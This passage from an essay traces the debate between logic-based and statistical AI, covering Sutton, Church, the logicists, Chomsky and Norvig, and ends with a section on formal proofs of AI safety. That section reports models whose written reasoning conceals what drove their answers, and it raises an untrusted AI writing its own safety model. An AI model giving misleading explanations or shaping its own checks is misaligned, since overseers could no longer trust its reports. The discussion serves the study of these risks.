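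Baidu's specially made noisy recordings and the mirrored photographs that trained the 2012 ImageNet winner support Brooks's claim that human work moved elsewhere, in these cases into preparing training data. But a labeller, unlike someone writing rules, only has to give the answer for one case at a time, which avoids the problem Polanyi described. Designs can also be reused for different tasks. Variants of the transformer now recognise speech, label images and translate, whereas SYSTRAN's dictionary entry for "meet" was useful only for translating from English into French.

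Brooks was partly wrong about convolution. He thought that making a network learn what convolution builds in would multiply the resources needed for training many times. A year later the vision transformer did learn it, though it needed more than 200 times as many pictures as ImageNet supplied.

Brooks's other objection is about the total resources a system needs. A child can learn some concepts from a few examples, and a brain runs on about 20 watts, while the computers in a self-driving car of the time needed about 2,500. Only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks. These points don't contradict Sutton's history, which is about which programs performed best, but they matter when choosing a program for a particular job. A classical planner that runs on one processor core may be the better choice even when a language model solves slightly more problems.

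### Do language models follow the lesson?

Many people cite Sutton's essay as a reason to build ever larger language models. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked whether Sutton agreed. Sutton said that language models clearly use massive computation, but that they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from what people have written. Sutton expects them to run short of text and be outperformed by systems that learn from experience, by acting and observing the results.

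Patel suggested using a language model as the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice. Sutton speculated that this was because people get locked into that approach.

The combination has worked in mathematics. AlphaProof began with a language model and then learned from its own successful proofs, and language models have since gone much further. Sutton said that proving theorems is a matter of computation with a definite goal, whereas a program has to learn the consequences of its actions from the physical world. Success in mathematics is therefore only limited evidence against his prediction.

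His position makes the lesson hard to refute. Language models would support it if they kept winning, because they use massive computation, and also if something else beat them, because they use human knowledge. These two readings depend on different meanings of "human knowledge". In the 2019 essay, the phrase mostly meant rules and features that researchers design, but in 2025 it also covered text that billions of people had written for other reasons. By that definition, IBM's 1988 translation system, which was trained on parliamentary debates, also used human knowledge.

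Sutton also nearly agreed with Brooks on one point. He said that the training procedure does nothing to ensure that networks cope well with new situations, and that researchers try different designs until one works: "The researchers did it." He still thought that the weak methods of search and learning "have just totally won" the old dispute. But he called the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years of history, which need not hold for the next 70.

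### Tests, funding and the pendulum

The way research was funded and evaluated may also have favoured statistical systems. An agency that pays for a lower error rate every year will tend to support methods that produce one, and the builders of a statistical system can retrain it on new data before each test and tune it directly to the score.

Church, who took part in the change, gives a similar account of language research. Around 1990 the field was in a "winter", a period when funding and interest had collapsed after years of large promises. Researchers had been struggling with problems that seemed to require full human understanding. Church and others proposed simpler tasks, such as tagging, on which they could make steady, measurable progress using the text that was becoming available. Church calls this picking low-hanging fruit and credits it with about 15 years of fairly stable results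 and funding.

The effect of how systems were evaluated is visible in a few places. SYSTRAN compared better with statistical translators when people judged the output than when it was scored with BLEU. In 2013, companies that sold information extraction and had no need to publish scores still used rules widely, though few research papers did. These companies often lacked labelled data as well, so publishing incentives explain only part of the difference.

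Measurement cannot be the main cause, though. The 1970s speech project also had numerical targets, and Harpy met them with a hand-written grammar. The choice of test also did not create an eleven-point lead on ImageNet. Shared tests even slowed statistical research in one respect. Banko and Brill point out that the average size of the training collections in one series of workshops hardly changed between 1995 and 2000, while the text available online grew enormously. Researchers kept using the same collections to keep their results comparable, so they missed what more text could do.

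Sutton sees movement in one direction, but Church sees a pendulum that swung from data in the 1950s to rules in the 1970s and back to data by the 1990s. In Church's account, each generation rebels against its teachers and leaves their arguments out of the textbooks, so the next generation has to rediscover them. In 2011 he suggested that the 2010s might bring a return to rules and theory, because the easy gains would run out.

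Church had specific limits in mind. Noam Chomsky had shown in the 1950s that models of short word sequences miss links between distant words. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 that programs which simply add up weighted evidence cannot learn certain combinations. Church met one of these in comments collected by operators at the telephone company AT&T. A scornful word was good news for the company if it described a competitor and bad news if it described AT&T. Suppose a program gives each word a fixed weight and treats a positive total as good news for AT&T. It would need all of these to hold:

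- shoddy + competitor > 0
- shoddy + AT&T < 0
- excellent + AT&T > 0
- excellent + competitor < 0

Adding the two lines that are above zero shows that the sum of the four weights is positive, but adding the other two shows that the same sum is negative. No weights can meet both conditions, however much text the program learns from.

Both limits were real, but neural networks overcame them in ways Church did not expect. A hidden layer can contain a unit that responds only when "shoddy" and "competitor" appear together, and attention can connect words at any distance. Church had thought that translation would make more and more use of grammar, and that speech recognisers would need to model stress, which distinguishes "politics" from "political". Translation systems improved enormously in the following years without being given grammar rules.

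The evidence for a regular cycle was always weak. Church says he drew the swings to make a point and did not fit them to data, and three periods are too few to establish a cycle. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, still describe a field whose fashions have changed "again and again", including a period when researchers thought of AI as applied logic. If logic-based methods have returned at all, they have done so in mathematics and planning, where proof checkers and planners are now used alongside language models. Even there, a learned model usually writes the proof or the formal problem.

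## What the record shows about purely logical architectures

Few of the systems that statistical methods outperformed were purely logical. The programs closest to pure deduction did badly on ordinary sentences but well on formal problems. People have still drawn broad conclusions about logic from this record. Some think deduction could never have produced everyday intelligence. Others think we can learn nothing about language from the success of statistical methods, or that machines need symbols to think reliably and safely.

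### McDermott and Dreyfus

Drew McDermott of Yale helped invent a logic for everyday reasoning before turning against the idea. His 1987 article "A Critique of Pure Reason" describes the plan of the *logicists*, who wanted to write down what people know in formal logic and decide later how a program would use it. This plan needs a way to tell, before any program exists, which conclusions the written facts support. Deduction provides one, since a conclusion follows if it must be true whenever the facts are. But if most everyday conclusions don't follow in this sense, the written facts leave open what a program should conclude.

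McDermott wrote, "Unfortunately, very few interesting inferences are deductions." For example, someone who sees an empty soda cup may infer that a person drank the soda, but the cup would look the same if the person had poured it away. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), an unsigned reply kept in John McCarthy's files, quotes that sentence from McDermott's article before its publication.

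Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed and pointed out that a program must also choose which deductions to make. From "The ship is in Manila" it can deduce "The ship is in Manila or Guam", "The ship is in Manila or the moon is green", and endless other valid statements, nearly all of them useless. The choice depends on the program's goals, which the premises don't state. Doyle still thought programmers should describe a system formally before building it, provided they describe its preferences and plans as well as its beliefs.

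Since the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had doubted that people's understanding consists of facts at all, a more radical objection than McDermott's doubt that everyday conclusions follow from the facts. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) is the last full edition of his argument. A reader who learns that a captain "ran into an old friend at the harbour" understands that the two met, not that they collided. A programmer could write a rule for this phrase, but the rule would need conditions, and the program would need further rules to recognise when those conditions hold. Dreyfus thought that in people this regress ends in bodily skills and shared practices, which nobody could turn into a list of statements.

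Cyc's history fits Dreyfus's argument, but it also fits the milder explanation that there were too many facts to write down. Language models support Dreyfus in one respect, since they handle phrases like this one without a list of stated facts. But they learned much of the background from text alone, which counts against his doubt that even a neural network would generalise as people do without something like a human body and human needs.

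### The logicists' replies

*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* answers McDermott by asking which inferences deduction can usefully carry out, rather than which inferences are deductions. Someone who has never studied geometry can see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, and geometers later made this a deduction. Similarly, checking that a program tests for prime numbers became a deduction once researchers gave programming languages exact meanings. The reply expected the same to happen for everyday physics after years of work. Proofs about software have since become practical on a large scale, but everyday physics still lacks an agreed set of definitions.

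Logicists also extended logic to conclusions that new information can overturn. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but everyday rules have exceptions. In *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (1987) repeats McCarthy's example of a car that will start if the fuel tank isn't empty and you turn the key, unless the carburettor is broken, the tank is full of water or someone has stuck a potato in the exhaust pipe. Nobody can list every exception in advance, a difficulty researchers call the *qualification problem*.

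A *non-monotonic logic* is one in which new premises can remove old conclusions. One version adds a catch-all condition to each rule:

for every x, if x is a ripe apple and x is not abnormal, then x is edible

The program assumes as few abnormal things as the known facts allow. It therefore concludes that a ripe apple is edible but withdraws that conclusion if it is told that the apple has worms and that wormy apples are abnormal.

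In 1986 Steve Hanks and McDermott showed that this method can fail on a very short story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. By default, loaded guns stay loaded and living people stay alive. Readers conclude that Fred dies, which requires one exception to the rule that living people stay alive. But the method also allows a version in which the gun became unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. That version also requires only one exception, so the method gives no basis for choosing between them.

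*Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), another unsigned reply from McCarthy's files, reports that one group had already solved this problem with two new formalisms. It calls logic "the only game in town" and predicts that anyone who finds another way to express common sense will end up "reintroducing most of logic".

Representing knowledge in formal logic has mostly failed for everyday language. Language models, which don't express their common sense in a formal notation, did far better than logic-based solvers at deciding what a pronoun refers to. Formal logic has been more successful in mathematics, where learned models now write formal proofs. McCarthy's aim of formalising common sense survives mainly within the field of knowledge representation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003).

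### What logic can express, what people can write and what machines can compute

Arguments about the limits of logic often combine three different limits. A notation may be unable to express a fact, people may be unable to write down all the facts, or a computer may be unable to work out their consequences in time.

The limit on expression is the least serious. Standard logic can express that one of two things is true without specifying which, or that every member of a class has some property without listing the members. It has no built-in way to express how likely something is, but Nilsson had proposed a *probabilistic logic* that adds one. It assigns a probability to each possible situation, and the probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the situations in which it is true.

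Suppose the probability that a ship has left Manila is 0.8, and the probability that "if the ship has left, it has the crate aboard" is 0.9. There are four possible situations:

| Ship has left | Crate aboard | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 0 to 0.2 |
| No | No | The rest of the 0.2 |

The if-then statement is false only in the second situation, so that situation has probability 0.1. That leaves 0.7 for the first. The probability that the crate is aboard is therefore between 0.7 and 0.9, and the premises don't determine it more exactly.

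Such answers are hard to compute. Two yes-or-no facts give four situations, but 30 facts give more than a billion, and Nilsson called the method "computationally quite intractable". In ordinary deduction, a suitable theorem prover will eventually find a proof if there is one, but it may search forever if there isn't. A prover can drop unpromising lines of search, as speech recognisers did, but it may then miss a proof.

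Writing down the facts has been the main obstacle in everyday reasoning. Nilsson conceded that deciding what to say is harder than designing a language to say it in. Arpit Sharma's pronoun solver, for example, did much better when people prepared its logical statements than when a program parsed the sentences.

The written facts must also agree with one another. Birnbaum (1991) objects in *Rigor mortis* that ordinary logic breaks down if they don't. Suppose one programmer writes that the ship is in Manila and another writes that it is not. A program can deduce from the first statement that "The ship is in Manila or Guam is made of cheese". The second statement rules out Manila, so the program concludes that Guam is made of cheese. It can prove any other statement in the same two steps. Cyc's builders reduced this danger by dividing its assertions into separate contexts. In a statistical system,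 contradictory training examples usually make the scores less decisive.

Nilsson accepted that the logicist plan might be wrong, but he thought the alternative was to write a specialised program for every task, which would be "too much work". He noted that if machines could use English as their language of knowledge, everything in books would be immediately available to them, though he considered English too ambiguous. Language models turned out to be an alternative he had not considered. A single model can do many tasks, and it learns from books without translating them into logic.

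### Chomsky and Norvig on what counts as success

At a 2011 MIT symposium, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Noam Chomsky about the success of probabilistic models of language. Chomsky replied that the models had some successes and many failures, and that their builders had a new notion of success, "approximating unanalyzed data". A similar complaint would apply to someone who predicts tides from old records without knowing that the moon causes them. Even excellent predictions wouldn't explain why there are tides.

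Norvig replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He had spent about 14 years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before he switched to probabilities. He agrees that engineering success isn't the goal of science but considers it evidence that a model has got something right. He also argues that understanding speech is inherently probabilistic, because a listener has to work out from a noisy signal what the speaker most likely meant.

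In one example, Norvig checked the spelling rule "I before E except after C" against a trillion words of English. "I before E" alone is right 79 percent of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75 percent, because words like "science" and "ancient" make "cie" almost three times as common as "cei".

This example doesn't fully answer Chomsky. Norvig concedes that a large table of letter sequences would spell much better than the rule without explaining anything. He also concedes that an explanation would need to mention sounds and the languages that words came from. He looked through recent issues of *Science* and *Cell* and judged every article to be more about accurate modelling than insight, but he admits he may be biased.

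The two men also disagree about what a theory of language should describe. According to Manning's *Probabilistic syntax* (2003), one of Chomsky's arguments is that probabilities describe the language people produce, whereas linguistics should describe the knowledge in a speaker's mind. If that is the aim, a good speech recogniser is weak evidence against Chomsky's linguistics. The failure of hand-written grammars in speech recognition is also weak evidence, because Chomsky did not propose his theories as designs for recognisers.

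### Colourless green ideas

Chomsky had, however, made one claim that researchers could test directly. In 1957 he argued that any statistical model would have to treat "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless, the same way as its reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colourless", which is ungrammatical, because he assumed that no part of either had ever occurred in English.

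This conclusion holds only if a model gives zero probability to everything it hasn't seen, and smoothing avoids that. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, tried the two sentences on a model that predicts each word from the one before it by way of 16 hidden classes:

P(next word | word) = sum over the classes of P(class | word) × P(next word | class)

Suppose that "green" leads to a certain class half the time, and that "ideas" makes up 0.2 percent of that class. This class alone then gives "ideas" a probability of 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001 after "green", even if "green ideas" never appears in the training text. The training procedure finds the classes without anyone having to define them. For 50,000 words, the class model has about 1.6 million numbers to estimate, while a table of all word pairs has 2.5 billion.

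After training on newspaper text, Pereira's model gave Chomsky's grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the same sentence reversed. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model that had no word classes. He trained it on books from 1800 to 1954, which could not have quoted Chomsky's example, and it rated the grammatical sentence about 10,000 times more probable.

These results refute Chomsky's claim that a statistical model must treat the two sentences alike. They don't show that probability can replace the idea of grammaticality. As Chomsky pointed out, "New York" is more common in text than "Dayton, Ohio" for reasons that have nothing to do with grammar. A short ungrammatical sentence such as "the ships is here" may well be more probable than a long grammatical one. In 2017 Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin explored whether probability could still be the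 basis of a theory of grammar. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues responded in 2018 in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*.

### Languages that people could not learn

The argument changed once language models could write fluent English. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that these models refuted Chomsky's approach because they had learned grammar without any built-in grammatical knowledge. The same year, Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in *The New York Times* that such programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If so, the way they learn cannot explain why human languages have some structures and not others.

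Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this claim by altering English text and training small GPT-2 models on it. They trained five models on each altered language and measured their perplexity on new text in that language. The models read *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

| Change to English | Difficulty compared with unaltered order |
|---|---|
| A new random order for every sentence | Greatest |
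| One fixed random order for each sentence length | Next greatest |
| Fixed reordering within groups of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | Greater for larger groups |
| Every second token first, then the others | Slightly greater |
| All or part of the sentence reversed | Little different |
| Verb marker moved four words or tokens later | Very slightly greater |

The last change tests a rule that depends on counting, which linguists often consider impossible in a human language. The control version replaces "sells" with "sell" and a separate singular marker, S, as in "The captain sell S two old ships to Guam". The counting version moves S four words to the right, giving "The captain sell two old ships to S Guam".

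Since perplexity hardly differed for these languages, the researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the marker in the right place. They expressed this as *surprisal*, the −log2 of the probability, so a marker with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 and one with probability 1/16 has a surprisal of 4. Surprisal was lowest for the control throughout training. The models learned the counting rules, but less well.

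Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who had worked on the study, later cited it as evidence that language models have learning biases that match human language. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) reject this reading. They point out that the hardest language has no word order to learn, and that the next hardest is really a different language for each sentence length, so both would be difficult for any learner. Models learned simple unnatural rules such as reversal with little difficulty, though these should be hard for a good model of human learning. Bowers and Mitchell describe similar results in three later studies, and add that language models need far more text than children do.

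Chomsky had cited an earlier study by Bowers and Mitchell, so they were also defending their own work, but their objection is a good one. Kallini and colleagues showed that "equal facility" is false as a general claim, but their results also show that these models can learn some very unnatural rules almost as easily as English. Tim Hunter also objected in 2025 that the study didn't compare its impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. A marker that comes directly after the verb is as easy to define by position as one that comes four words later. A better test would compare a counting rule with one that puts the marker after the object, however long the object is.

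The experiments also rely on untested assumptions about which languages people can't learn, since nobody has raised a child to speak one. They concern human learning more than the choice between logic and statistics in engineering. If children do have built-in grammatical knowledge, it might help explain how they learn from so little speech, but programmers might still be unable to write it down.

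### Systematic thought and hybrid systems

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought must use symbols because it is *systematic*. Anyone who can understand "The captain trusts the sailor" can also understand "The sailor trusts the captain". A symbolic system explains this, because both sentences combine the same symbols by the same rule. A neural network might learn to handle one sentence and not the other. Its designers could train it on both, but nothing about a network guarantees that if it has one ability, it will also have the other.

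The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which all end in 0. It copied new even numbers correctly, but when he gave it an odd number, it still put 0 at the end. The last digit of the output had always been 0 during training, so the network hadn't learned to connect it with the input. A program with the rule "output x" copies any number. Marcus has argued since the 1990s that AI needs explicit variables like x, and that it should combine them with learning.

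Later experiments showed that training can give neural networks much of the ability to combine words systematically, which their design doesn't guarantee. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that networks that had learned "jump" and "walk twice" usually failed at "jump twice". Five years later they trained a standard network on a long series of small made-up languages, and it combined new words about as systematically as people did.

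The planning tests with random names measured systematicity on a larger scale. The random names made no difference to the classical planners. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only slightly fewer. Language models therefore still lacked the full systematicity that planners have by design, but the gap had become small.

Marcus's case for hybrids has both gained and lost support. In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models failed completely on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles became large enough, even when the models were given a method for solving them. Critics replied that some of the test's other puzzles had no solution and that some answers were too long for the models to write out. The later planning results, which included some very long plans, are evidence against a fixed limit of this kind.

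In July 2025 Marcus argued that the industry was adopting hybrids anyway, because the best models had begun to write and run ordinary computer programs to get their answers. The same month, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind met the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary mathematical language and no proof checker. So a network did not need a symbolic program to reason well about these problems. People still had to read the proofs to know they were right, and the Riemann proof was far too long for that. The evidence for symbols is stronger as tools and checks outside a network than as a necessary part of it.

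### Proofs that a system is safe

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed controlling powerful AI by allowing systems to run only with a formal proof that they meet stated requirements. A proof checker would verify the proof, so people would not have to trust the AI that found it.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a general version with three parts. A *world model* describes how a system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states what must not happen, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. For a ship's autopilot, the world model might cover steering, speed and currents, and the specification might require the ship to stay 500 metres from every charted reef.

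People may not be able to spot a dangerous plan by reading a system's reasoning. A logic-based program can record every deduction, but the record may be too long for anyone to understand. A language model writes its reasoning in ordinary language, which is easier to read but may be misleading. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving models sample questions whose answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

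The main objection to proofs of safety is that the world model brings back the problem that Cyc and the logicists faced. The autopilot's proof doesn't cover a rope around the propeller or a false satellite signal if nobody included them in the model. Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, used a nuclear power plant to make a similar point about logic. One small theory of the plant may imply that it is safe on a given day, while another implies that it is not. Both proofs can be valid, and deduction can't show which theory fits the plant.

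This limits how much a proof can lower the total risk:

chance of harm ≤ chance of harm according to the model + chance that the model leaves out something important

If a proof limits the first chance to at most one in a million but the second is one in a hundred, the total is still about one in a hundred, and a stricter proof would hardly lower it.

Supporters can reply that learned systems could write the world model as well as the proofs. Cyc's staff had to think of each exception themselves, whereas a language model has read about many ropes and propellers. This answers the objection about labour well, and Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries show that verification already takes less work than it did. But people would still have to test whether the world model matches the world, and those tests provide statistical evidence. If the AI that writes the world model is the one whose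 safety is in doubt, they would also need an independent check on what it left out.

However, a world model doesn't always have to be detailed, because limits on what can happen may be enough. If the ship never moves faster than 12 metres a second and needs at most 100 seconds to turn away, it can travel no more than 1,200 metres before it has turned. An autopilot that starts to turn at least 1,700 metres from a reef will therefore stay at least 500 metres away, whatever the current does within those limits. But the ship will often turn earlier than necessary.

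This approach suits software and machines whose limits engineers can measure. It is much harder to apply to an assistant that talks with millions of people, because nobody has an exact definition of harm or reliable limits on how people will respond to what the assistant writes.
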